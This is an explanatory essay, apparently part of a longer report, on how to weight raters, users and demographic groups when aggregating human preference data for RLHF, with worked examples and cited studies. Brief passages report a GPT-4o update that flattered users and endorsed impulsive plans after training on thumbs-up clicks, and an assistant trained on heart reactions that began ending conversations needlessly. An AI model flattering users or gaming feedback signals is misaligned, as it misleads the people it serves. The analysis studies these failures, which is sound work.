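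There is little direct evidence on whether prolific workers prefer different responses from other workers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* includes a second analysis that controls for particularly prolific workers, and the main results hardly change. But those results concern which models were hardest to break, and the researchers assigned workers to models at random, so prolific workers could do little to distort the comparison. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether their preferences differ.

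Kilcher and colleagues suspect that they do, writing that the uneven participation in OpenAssistant "likely leads to over-representation" of engaged users' values and interests. They didn't measure the effect, but call for more research. Bai and colleagues say that people who had done the task many times may also have moved on to more esoteric conversations, because the researchers discouraged repetition. Outside researchers can't easily check this in Anthropic's public comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues list as not separated by rater.

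The small gap between averages per pair and per annotator in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* is evidence against a large effect from weighting, but those averages measure how inconsistent people's ratings are, not which responses they prefer. The choice of raters can matter a lot in the same paper. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If people who work quickly complete more comparisons and are less consistent, equal weight per comparison would amplify the least reliable judgments. That's a plausible worry for work paid by the task, but these results don't test it.

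### Feedback that users volunteer

An assistant's users can supply far more feedback than hired raters, but only some choose to, and each can do so as often as they like. They usually react to a single response instead of comparing two. A developer can train a reward model to predict these reactions, with one loss term per response, so the same question arises of how to weight the terms.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta used Love reactions, hearts that users can add to a response, as training data. About 0.1 percent of responses received one. The reactions clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. The researchers built a training set of one million responses and raised the proportion with a heart to 10 percent. Relative to responses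 without a heart, each response with one therefore counted about 110 times as much as it would have in a random sample. They describe no weight or limit per user.

They then trained three versions of an assistant, giving the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent with a weight of 0.3. The assistant became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. With the larger weight, it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, because users had sent hearts in response to farewells in the training data. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and helpfulness scores fell. People who use an assistant to fix spreadsheets rarely send it a heart, so they had little influence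 on this part of its training.

In the live test, Han and colleagues also calculated statistical significance as if each of the million prompts per version were independent. If some users send hearts much more readily than others, reactions from the same user are correlated and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. The 9.7 percent gain had a p-value of 0.034, so it would lose significance at the usual 5 percent level if this correlation increased the variance by more than about 17 percent. The 28 percent gain would remain significant even with an eightfold increase in variance.

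In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

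OpenAI's explanation covers the weight of user feedback relative to other rewards, but not how much each user counted within that feedback, whether OpenAI limited anyone's clicks, or what fraction of users clicked. So we can't tell whether frequent clickers had an outsized influence on the update. Giving each user equal weight would have helped if a small group had rewarded flattery, but not if most users did.

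OpenAI's tests before release looked good, but they don't settle this either, because they relied partly on aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. If OpenAI pooled all clicks to calculate these rates, frequent clickers had extra influence on the tests as well as on the training.

Public websites where people compare anonymous models also attract a particular set of volunteers. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from one such site, LMArena, and found that about 30 percent of the prompts were about programming and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79 percent of these greetings, although the responses were often nearly identical. Simply adding up the votes gives each of these the same weight as a careful comparison of two medical answers.

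### The efficiency argument

The main argument for equal weight per comparison is that it uses all the data and gives the most precise estimate if raters are interchangeable. Suppose every comparison is an independent draw with the same chance $s$ of favouring the direct response. A weighted share then has variance

$$s(1-s)\,\frac{\sum_n w_n^2}{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2},$$

which is smallest when all the weights are equal. Statisticians call the inverse of the fraction the effective sample size, because it is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision.

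Weighting comparisons unequally can reduce precision. In a simplified version of Anthropic's data, 20 raters supply about 6,770 comparisons each and 95 supply about 360 each. With equal weight per comparison, the effective sample size is the full 169,352. With equal weight per rater, it drops to about 49,000, because most of the weight falls on the minority of comparisons that come from less active raters. If the task is to identify the more accurate of two answers and all raters are equally good at it, equal weight per rater loses as much precision as discarding 71 percent of the data.

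The argument fails when raters disagree because they want different things. If each rater has a firm preference, a thousand answers from one person give no more information about the population's preferences than one answer. We can apply the same formula to raters instead of comparisons by replacing $w_n$ with each rater's total weight. The plain sum then gives the precision of only 31 equally weighted raters, while equal weight per rater gives the precision of all 115. Most data fall between these extremes, and the most precise weights depend on how much raters differ.

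The number of comparisons a rater makes is also a poor measure of accuracy, since a careless rater can produce more of them in an hour than a careful one. A developer who thinks prolific raters deserve more influence because they have more practice could measure their accuracy and weight them by that instead. Anthropic vetted its most prolific crowdworkers, but mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Bai and colleagues expected good writers to be better judges too, but they didn't select people on the quality of their choices, and later found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time.

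### Pay, spare time and repeated votes

When every comparison has equal weight, business decisions about where to hire raters and how to pay them can determine whose preferences prevail. Anthropic hired raters through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80 percent of the total. If the two groups had wanted different things from an assistant, the Upwork workers' preferences would have had about a quarter of the weight of the Mechanical Turk workers' preferences. Paying by the hour doesn't prevent such imbalances by itself. OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour, and five of them still supplied half the data.

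Among volunteers, spare time and publicity have the same effect. OpenAssistant received many messages in Spanish because prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community promoted it. It also awarded points for completed tasks and ranked contributors on leaderboards, which encouraged people to complete more. Of the 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26.

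Equal weight per comparison also allows repeated voting, which would be fraud in an election. A rater who judges twice as many pairs has twice the influence. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers used templates to produce many similar attacks, and payment by the task gives workers a reason to do so. Someone who wanted to shift an assistant's politics could use the same method.

One defence of giving frequent users more weight is that an assistant affects them more. Bachmann and colleagues count being more affected as a possible reason for giving people more say. But clicks are a poor measure of how much someone uses an assistant or relies on it. In Meta's data, clicks depended heavily on what people used the assistant for.

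Another reply is to keep the plain sum but cap each person's total weight. With a cap of $C$, each comparison from rater $i$ has weight $\min(1, C/N_i)$. Raters below the cap keep full weight per comparison, and everyone above it has total weight $C$. In the ten-rater example, a cap of 20 comparisons lowers the direct response's share from 66.7 to 57 percent, and a cap of 10 lowers it to 40 percent, the same share as under equal weight per rater.

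A cap on comparisons per rater is a compromise between equal weight per comparison and equal weight per rater. The table shows the effect of a 1,000-comparison cap on the simplified version of Anthropic's data.

| Weighting | Weight of the 20 busiest raters | Effective comparisons, if raters are interchangeable | Effective raters, if each has a firm preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per comparison | 80% | 169,000 | 31 |
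| Cap of 1,000 | 37% | 79,000 | 90 |
| Equal per rater | 17% | 49,000 | 115 |

Lowering the weights is better than discarding the extra comparisons, which would leave only about 54,000. A developer could also limit how many comparisons each person makes, but would then have to recruit and train more people, and some raters would lose income. The cap of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer who tried several caps and kept the one with the most convenient result would be choosing the outcome. Setting the cap before looking at anyone's preferences would be safer.

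Caps also require a record of who made each comparison, which some feedback systems avoid collecting. The French government's public comparison site has gathered more than 250,000 votes without requiring accounts. It stores only short-term session identifiers, which protects privacy and makes it easier to take part (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). But nobody can reliably link one person's votes across visits, so a cap could limit votes per session but not per person. More than 1.5 million students are expected to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. With equal weight per vote, their influence on the combined ranking will depend on how often they vote.

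## Equal weight per rater

Sana and colleagues write of "one person, one voice", echoing the democratic rule of one person, one vote. That rule is clear in an election with one question, but it can mean two different things for preference data, because raters judge many prompts and some judge more than others.

Equal total weight, the $1/N_i$ weighting that Sana and colleagues use, gives every rater the same total weight over the whole dataset. Equal weight per rater on each prompt instead counts each rater once per prompt. If rater $i$ made $n_{ix}$ comparisons on prompt $x$, each comparison has weight $1/n_{ix}$, so every combination of rater and prompt has the same total weight.

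### Two readings of one person, one vote

In the ten-rater example, the direct response gets 40 percent on each of prompts 1 to 10 if every rater counts equally on that prompt. It gets 18 percent if every rater has the same total weight across all prompts, because the four busy raters have two-thirds of their weight on prompt 11.

| | Equal total weight | Equal weight on each question |
|---|---|---|
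| Direct's share on each of prompts 1 to 10 | 18% | 40% |
| Direct's share overall | 40% | 42% |
| Overall, if the extra comparisons cover ten new prompts | 40% | 57% |

Suppose a busy rater and a less active one swap answers on prompt 1. The direct response still has four votes to the other's six. But if raters have equal total weight, its share on that prompt rises from 18 to 27 percent, because one of its votes now comes from the less active rater, whose vote has three times the weight of the busy rater's. So only equal weight on each prompt satisfies anonymity on a single prompt. Equal total weight satisfies a similar condition for the whole dataset, because the average over raters doesn't change if two raters swap their overall rates of choosing directness.

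It is often impossible to give everyone who judges a prompt the same weight on it and also give every rater the same total weight. The busy raters judged everything that the others judged, plus prompt 11. If raters have equal weight on each prompt they share, the busy raters' totals can match the others' only if prompt 11 has no weight.

The two versions also reward different behaviour. With equal total weight, a rater gains influence on a prompt by skipping other prompts. If one of the busy raters had skipped prompt 11, that rater's weight on each of the other prompts would have tripled, and the direct response's share on those prompts would have risen to 25 percent. Equal weight on each question rewards covering many prompts. A busy rater who judges ten new prompts has twice the total weight of someone who judges only the first ten, which is why the direct response wins in the last row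 of the table.

Giving each rater equal total weight therefore seems better suited to general traits such as directness, which a reward model learns from all prompts together. Giving raters equal weight on each question makes more sense for disputes about a particular request, where people would expect each rater's vote to count the same.

### Putting the weights into training

Both versions require a record of who made each comparison, which many public datasets don't include. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tried to estimate raters' reliability from HelpSteer2, which has no rater identifiers. They used each judgment's position in the list as a substitute, which gave them six stand-in raters for 11,824 pairs. Scoring patterns differed across the six positions, but each position may contain judgments from many people,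 so equal weight per position wouldn't ensure equal weight per rater.

With identifiers, a developer can multiply each comparison's penalty by its weight. Sana and colleagues then divide by each batch's total weight, which distorts the result when batches are small. In the ten-rater example with a single shared score gap, randomly drawn batches of one comparison give the direct response 67 percent, the same as the plain sum. Batches of 2 give 56 percent, batches of 8 give 44 percent and batches of 32 give about 41 percent, close to the intended 40. When training runs on several processors, Sana and colleagues add up the weights across all of them before dividing, which makes the effective batch larger. Dividing by the average weight in the whole dataset would avoid the distortion.

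Drawing a rater at random and then one of that rater's comparisons also avoids it, because every drawn comparison has the same weight. But each comparison from a less active rater comes up more often. In 180 draws from the ten-rater example, each of a less active rater's comparisons appears 1.8 times on average, and each of a busy rater's appears 0.6 times.

This is a bigger problem for people who made very few comparisons. The version of PRISM that Sana and colleagues prepared has 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, or about 41 each. If every rater had the same total weight, one rater's only comparison would count as much as all 41 from an average rater. A reward model could memorise that comparison, and a single choice is weak evidence of what someone generally prefers.

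A simple remedy is to set a minimum, such as ten comparisons, for a full vote. Each comparison's weight becomes $1/\max(N_i, 10)$, so a rater with one comparison has a tenth of a vote and everyone with at least ten has a full one. A cap of ten comparisons per rater gives the same weights, apart from a constant factor.

The number of comparisons a rater contributes also depends on how often they give tied scores. PRISM's raters scored several responses at a time, and Sana and colleagues turned every unequal pair of scores into a comparison. Someone who gives four responses four different scores produces six comparisons, while someone who gives three of them the same score produces three. Giving each rater equal total weight prevents this difference from affecting their overall influence.

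### What equal votes cost in precision

Weighting raters equally usually means weighting comparisons unequally, which lowers the effective sample size, $(\sum_n w_n)^2/\sum_n w_n^2$. In the ten-rater example with equal total weight, 120 comparisons have weight 1/30 and 60 have weight 1/10. The weights sum to 10 and their squares to 0.733, so the effective sample size is $100/0.733$, or about 136 of the 180 comparisons. Weighting each question equally gives 108, mainly because the 80 comparisons on prompt 11 count as only four votes.

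With weights of $1/N_i$, the formula simplifies to the number of raters times the harmonic mean of their comparison counts. Harmonic means are very sensitive to small numbers. If an eleventh rater joins and makes a single comparison, the effective sample size drops from 136 to 70, even though the dataset has grown. If raters need at least ten comparisons for a full vote, the effective sample size rises to 137 instead.

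These figures exaggerate the cost when raters have stable preferences. The proof of the formula in *balance* (2023), a paper about a software package for reweighting survey samples, assumes that observations are uncorrelated. One person's choices usually are correlated. If any two choices by the same rater have correlation $\rho$, the variance of that rater's average is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + (N_i - 1)\rho}{N_i}.$$

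Extra comparisons from the same person then add less and less information. With the comparison counts in the ten-rater example, giving each rater equal total weight is more precise than the plain sum once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.06, provided that raters who make many comparisons don't have different preferences from the rest. At a correlation of 0.2, the plain sum has 17 percent more variance.

### What counts as one rater

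Equal total weight gives people a reason to open several accounts. If three of the four busy raters each split their comparisons between two accounts, seven of the 13 accounts favour directness, and the direct response wins with 54 percent of the weight. Splitting an account changes nothing under equal weight per comparison, and under equal weight on each question it helps only if both accounts judge the same prompt.

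Conitzer and colleagues discuss a condition called false-name-proofness, which requires that nobody can benefit from taking part under several accounts. They note that this matters for votes over the internet but not for a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. Hired raters are in between, since an employer usually knows whom it pays, but accounts can still be shared or sold. If the raters were the general public, a developer would need identity checks, which discourage participation and put privacy at risk. Requiring a minimum number of comparisons for a full vote limits the damage without such checks, because splitting then at worst restores equal weight per comparison. If the minimum is ten, someone who makes 30 comparisons can get three votes by splitting them among three accounts, but more accounts don't help.

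A contractor firm raises the opposite problem, because its employees are different people but may not give independent judgments. Suppose 50 of them judge the same pair, and their rulebook makes their answers correlated at 0.5. The firm then has 50 votes, but the answers contain only about as much information as two independent ones. Conitzer and colleagues mention this kind of influence as a possible reason to depart from equal votes. If the rulebook determines the answer, the comparison records its author's policy, and hiring more staff shouldn't give that policy more votes. A developer could record each rater's employer and check how much the result changes when the firm counts as one rater.

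Raters' judgments can be correlated even without a rulebook. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift what many raters reward in the same direction. Adding raters from the same workplace wouldn't remove such a shift, and neither would quality checks based on agreement. This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from people who compare an assistant's responses.

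Equal total weight per rater gives specialists much more influence on the prompts they judge. Suppose nine generalists each judge 10 medical prompts and 90 others, while a tenth rater judges only the 10 medical ones. If each rater's total weight is 1, the specialist has a weight of 0.10 on each medical prompt and the nine generalists have 0.09 between them, so the specialist can outvote all nine. That might be good if the specialist is a doctor and the prompt is about a dosage. But the weights would be the same if the software that assigns prompts had happened to send this person only medical ones. Giving raters equal weight on each prompt would give all ten the same say on the medical prompts, and the developer could then openly add weight for medical knowledge.

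The specialist may prefer caution in medical answers and directness everywhere else, but the dataset includes only their preference for caution. If the reward model learns one general trade-off between caution and directness, the specialist's full weight will favor caution on every topic.

Careless raters do less harm when each rater has equal total weight than when each comparison has equal weight, because clicking faster doesn't give them more influence. But they still count as much as careful raters. Purely random clicks pull the expected result towards 50 percent, which shrinks a majority without reversing it, but careless clicks that lean in one direction can reverse it.

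### Weighting people by reliability

An obvious response to careless raters is to weight people by how reliable they are. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give examples of some unreliable ratings. One rater in PRISM saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests are, one person gave a score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

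Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to judge requests less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating, so their ratings don't simply add noise that cancels out. However, the measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Requests on the same theme can differ in severity, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones could look as inconsistent as someone who answers erratically. Removing raters who look inconsistent could remove a considered, more permissive view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way improves a reward model.

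Repeating identical questions gives a cleaner measure of a rater's consistency, but it takes a lot of data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater and suggest that repeats make up 5 to 8 percent of each person's work. At those rates, a rater would have to judge roughly 190 to 400 items, far more than the median rater judged in PRISM or Community Alignment. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If a rater's true rate of consistent answers is 80 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but not to make fine distinctions among ordinary raters.

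Huang and colleagues avoid repeated questions by comparing raters' answers to estimate each rater's reliability. Their method assumes each pair has a hidden true preference. It alternates between inferring that preference from the answers, giving more weight to reliable raters, and updating its estimate of each rater's accuracy. It then drops pairs it infers to be ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

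They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, against a baseline that gave raters equal votes on each pair. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with direct preference optimization, the method raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates, which gave 45.4 percent on their own. Reducing the weight of contested pairs without those estimates gave 42.5 percent. With a Qwen 2.5 model, the method lowered the win rate from 78.2 to 77.1 percent.

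These results support reliability weighting if the aim is to do well on benchmarks in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. They don't show that the trained model reflects its raters' preferences more fairly. The method classified 29 percent of MultiPref's pairs as ties and removed them, compared with 12 percent under equal votes. Some of those pairs were probably ambiguous, but raters may have wanted different things in others.

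The ten-rater example shows how badly the assumption of a true preference can fail. Suppose a simple version of the method estimates one accuracy per rater, starting from the majority verdict on each pair. The data fit perfectly if the six cautious raters are always right and the four direct raters are always wrong, and the estimates converge to those values. The method then counts the four direct raters' unanimous choices of the direct response on prompt 11 as evidence for the cautious response, because it estimates that these raters are always wrong. Huang and colleagues write that their hidden preference isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the method still rates a stable minority as inaccurate.

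Other 2026 work gives reason to doubt that such minorities are just careless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that were each labelled by three annotators, who highlighted the words that justified their choice. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlights overlapped about as much (0.59) as when they agreed (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, which is hard to explain by inattentive reading. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that developers who pursue high agreement scores end up removing annotators with divergent views.

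Reliability can mean agreeing with other raters or being consistent with oneself. The distinction matters because a rater who always prefers blunt answers can be perfectly consistent but often disagree with others. Agreement with others is useful evidence of accuracy when a question has a correct answer, but for matters of taste it mostly measures how popular a rater's preferences are.

Self-consistency is a safer basis for excluding people who click at random, but an imperfect guide to how much weight the rest should have. Someone who picks the direct response three times out of four may have a real but weak preference, and their mixed answers already pull the result less than a firm preference would. Reducing their weight as well would discount the same uncertainty twice. Consistent raters may also be judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may always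 read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

The evidence therefore supports checking raters for random answers and weighting them by accuracy on factual questions, but it doesn't yet support replacing equal votes with reliability scores when raters disagree about what they want.

### Raters and the people an assistant affects

Giving each rater an equal vote doesn't give equal influence to everyone an assistant affects, because no weighting of comparisons can give a vote to someone who made none. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people who give feedback from the stakeholder population, which is everyone the system affects. Some stakeholders, such as small children, might need someone else to represent them.

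Medical statisticians face the same limit. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* gives the example of a dental study in which patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones. Averaging over patients rather than teeth stops people with many teeth from dominating the result, but both averages leave out patients who have lost all their teeth. Similarly, people who stopped using an assistant because it served them badly won't appear in its feedback, even if the developer weights the remaining users equally.

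Those who do take part may also be unrepresentative. In the ten-rater example, two raters belong to group 2. If half of the assistant's users resemble group 2, equal weight per rater gives each of those users a quarter as much influence as every other user. The direct response loses with 40 percent of the raters' votes, although 62.5 percent of users would support it if the raters in each group are typical of that group's users.

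## Equal weight per demographic group

Under equal weight per group, every group has the same total weight, however many raters it has. With $G$ groups, each rater in a group of $R_g$ raters has a total weight of $1/(G R_g)$, so a rater in a smaller group has more weight.

If 90 of 100 raters belong to one group and 10 to another, equal weight per group gives each rater in the large group a weight of 1/180 and each rater in the small group a weight of 1/20. One member of the small group therefore counts as much as nine members of the large one.

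Equal weight per group can overturn a near-consensus. If all ten members of the small group prefer a cautious response and 89 of the other 90 raters prefer a direct one, the direct response has 98.9 percent support in the large group and none in the small one, an average of 49.4 percent. The cautious response therefore wins, although 89 of the 100 raters prefer the direct one. Post-stratification would give the small group half of the weight only if it made up half of the target population.

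### The case for protecting small groups

The argument for equal weight per group is that when people count equally, larger groups outvote a small group on every question, including those that matter most to the small group, and that giving each group an equal voice would protect it.

Standard training favours larger groups. *PAFO* (2026), which develops personalised reward models, starts from the observation that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority group's preferences. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the majority's lead. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, any majority, however small, gets its preferred response every time.

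But a small group loses on every question only if its members mostly agree with one another and most other people disagree with them. When the large group is divided, the small one can decide the result. If the 90 raters in the large group split 48 to 42 in favour of the direct response and all ten members of the small group prefer the cautious one, the cautious response wins by 52 to 48 with equal weight per rater.

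There is some evidence that different reward models represent the same demographic groups poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the scores of several reward models with demographic groups' answers to opinion surveys, and finds that each group ranks in a similar place for every model. This doesn't show that small group size is the cause, because reward models usually start out as language models, which may share biases from their training text.

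Some questions also matter far more to a small group. In the college-admissions example, low-income students badly needed information that the other customers would only slightly prefer not to read. Such differences support giving a group extra weight on the prompts that affect it most, by an amount that depends on how strongly they affect it. But equal weight per group applies to every prompt, including requests to fix a spreadsheet, in which the small group has no special stake. The ratio of nine to one also comes purely from head counts. If the groups had 99 members and one member, it would be 99 to one on the same questions.

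Whether equal weight protects a group depends on how many groups there are. If every rater counts equally, a group with a tenth of the raters has 10 percent of the weight. With two groups, equal weight per group raises that to 50 percent, so the group can't do worse than a tie if its members all agree. With ten groups, its share stays at 10 percent, and the other nine can outvote it as easily as before. With twenty, its share drops to 5 percent.

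A developer who mainly wants to protect the worst-served group can use the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) does, and train the assistant to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group is least satisfied. Equal group weights are instead meant to produce a high average across groups. If one assistant would give three groups satisfaction scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another would give them 6, 6 and 4, a developer using equal weights would choose the first, while one using the egalitarian rule would choose the second. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a formula by Park and colleagues (2024) that, applied to groups, connects the two aims, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_g e^{\alpha r_g}\big)$, where $G$ is the number of groups and $r_g$ is group $g$'s reward. It approaches the average as $\alpha$ goes to zero and the minimum as $\alpha$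 goes to minus infinity. *APPA*'s own method modifies this formula and keeps shifting weight towards groups that have done badly so far. In tests on survey questions with three small language models, it improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 percent compared with equal weights, and usually kept overall results above those of the egalitarian rule. The targets were a model's predictions of each group's survey answers, so the tests don't show how real raters would judge the assistants. The egalitarian rule also has a serious weakness with small samples, because two erratic raters could steer the whole assistant if their group appeared to be the worst off.

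Kim and colleagues want the assistant to give each response in proportion to the number of people who like it best, without giving small groups extra weight. If 10 percent of people liked the cautious response best, the assistant would ideally give it about a tenth of the time. Nobody has to label the groups, because each one consists of the people who share a favourite response. But different populations can produce identical pairwise comparisons, so the exact shares can't always be recovered and the method guarantees only a weaker form of proportionality. A user who asks once still gets a single answer, which may be the one they like least.

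Equal group weights can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to protecting any group. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted how people in 131 countries had answered survey questions. A language model wrote several perspectives for each demographic group, and a model then predicted the answers that followed from each perspective. The researchers held these predictions fixed and changed only the group weights. Equal weights gave the smallest error in seven of eight tests, though the margins were small. With Qwen3-14B, for example, the distance from the real answers was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights. Population weights would have been right if the predictions had been accurate, because the target was the whole country's answers.

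Wu and colleagues found that predictions were worse for groups with larger population weights, which helps explain the result. They also tried "inverse" weights, proportional to one minus each group's population share. These did almost as well as equal weights, as expected, since with many groups the inverse weights are all close to one and so nearly equal. The experiment is weak evidence for equal weights in preference data, because real raters don't have the same pattern of errors as a model imitating them.

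### Who belongs to which group

Equal weight per group requires a list of groups, and the list determines the weights. Suppose five ethnic groups count equally and the developer splits one of them into three. The combined weight of its members rises from 20 to 43 percent, even though the raters and their preferences are the same. Such splits are easy to justify, since "Asian" can reasonably be one category or half a dozen.

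Redrawing the groups changed the winner in the ten-rater example, and it can change the result much more. Suppose 10 of 100 raters prefer the direct response. If a developer puts one of them in a group alone and everyone else in a second group, the direct response's share becomes 54.5 percent. If nine of them each get their own group and everyone else is in a tenth, it becomes 90 percent. These groups are obviously contrived, but a developer who tries age bands, then countries, then religions may find a convenient result using ordinary groups. As with a cap on comparisons, choosing the groups before looking at anyone's preferences prevents this.

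People also belong to several groups at once, but the group formula puts each rater in exactly one. A developer could group a 70-year-old Kenyan woman by age, nationality or gender. If the developer weights countries equally, older people may still have very little influence.

One solution is to treat every combination of attributes as a group. Suppose 90 of the 100 raters come from one country and 10 from another, and 80 are young and 20 are old.

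| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Large country | 74 | 16 |
| Small country | 6 | 4 |

If the four combinations of country and age group count equally, each country and each age group has half of the weight. But an old rater from the small country counts 18.5 times as much as a young rater from the large one. Calculating weights for country and age separately and averaging them reduces this ratio to about 6, but the small country then has only 32 percent of the weight instead of half.

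The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Six age bands, two genders, four levels of education, five religions and five ethnic groups make 1,200 combinations. Community Alignment's 3,603 raters would average three per combination, and many combinations would have none. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because a model can write perspectives for any combination. They estimate how common each combination is by multiplying the population shares of its attributes, which assumes that the attributes are independent. A language model removes the combinations it classifies as implausible. A developer with human raters has to merge categories instead, and so must again decide how to divide the groups.

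People within a group also disagree. Averaging accounts for part of this, because a divided group affects the result less than a united one. But the extra weight depends on which group people belong to, not on what they prefer. In the 90/10 example, a member of the small group who agrees with the majority still counts nine times as much as anyone in the large group, including those who share the small group's usual preference. If preferences vary much more within groups than between them, equal weight per group does little for minority opinions. If all groups have the same average preference, it only adds noise.

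### Two raters with half the weight

Suppose the small group has two raters and the large one has 98. If everyone has a firm preference between two options and both groups are evenly divided in the wider population, the observed share of the small group preferring a given option will be 0 or 100 percent half of the time. Equal weight per group puts half the weight on those two raters, which gives the overall share a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points under equal weight per rater.

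The effective number of raters equals the number of groups times the harmonic mean of their sizes. With 100 raters, that gives 36 for the 90/10 split and about 8 for the 98/2 split. The best way to avoid this loss of precision is to recruit more people from small groups. If the developer hires 50 raters from each group, equal weight per group doesn't reduce precision.

When more recruitment isn't possible, statisticians often use shrinkage, which moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average. The developer replaces the group's observed share $s_g$ with

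$$\lambda_g s_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\bar s, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{R_g}{R_g + k},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average over all raters. The constant $k$ is the variance of preferences within groups divided by the variance of true support between groups. If the members of each group are about evenly divided, the variance within groups is 0.25. If true support differs between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance between them is 0.01, so $k$ is 25. A group of two then keeps 7 percent of its own estimate, a group of 25 keeps half, and a group of 225 keeps 90 percent.

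If the developer averages these adjusted shares across the two groups, each member of the two-person group counts about 2.5 times as much as each member of the group of 98. Without shrinkage, the ratio would be 49. Shrinkage is a sensible way to estimate what the small group wants, but it pulls the estimate towards the majority's preferences, most strongly for the groups with the fewest raters, which are often the ones equal weighting was supposed to help. Two groups are also too few to estimate $k$ well, so the developer would need data from many groups or have to assume a value.

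A simpler compromise lets a group's total weight rise more slowly than its size, for example in proportion to the square root of its number of raters. The developer could also divide half the weight equally among groups and the other half in proportion to size. The table compares these options for the 90/10 split. Its last column assumes that each rater has a firm preference.

| Rule | Small group's share of the weight | Weight of a small-group member relative to a large-group member | Effective raters |
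|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per rater | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Shrinkage with $k = 25$ | 19% | 2.1 | 92 |
| Square root of group size | 25% | 3 | 80 |
| Half equal, half by size | 30% | 3.9 | 69 |
| Equal per group | 50% | 9 | 36 |

The square-root rule keeps most of the precision and gives the small group a weight two and a half times its share of the raters. All the compromises depend on how the developer defines the groups, but less than equal weight per group does.

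### When each group has a single vote

The square root also appears in the theory of two-tier voting, where people vote within districts or countries and each district or country then casts one undivided vote. A developer creates the same structure by replacing each group's comparisons with a majority label.

This can produce a majority inversion, also called the referendum paradox, in which the side with fewer supporters wins more groups. Suppose three groups have 100 raters each, and 55, 55 and 10 of them prefer the direct response. It wins two of the three groups, though only 40 percent of all raters prefer it. In Britain's 1951 election, Labour won 48.7 percent of the vote and 295 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0 percent and 321 seats.

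An illustration in *Gerrymandering*, a textbook chapter, divides the same 50 voters into five districts in three ways. A party with 40 percent of the voters wins two seats, none or three, depending on where the lines are drawn. If the districts are the same size, the party's average support across them is 40 percent in all three cases.

How often inversions happen depends on how opinions vary. In *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) calculate the probability for large groups of equal size. In one of their models, each group's support for an option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, independently of the other groups. With three groups, the probability of a two-to-one split is then 3/4. The side that won only one group has more supporters overall if its margin there is larger than the other two margins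 combined, which happens one time in six. The probability of an inversion is therefore $3/4 \times 1/6$, or 12.5 percent.

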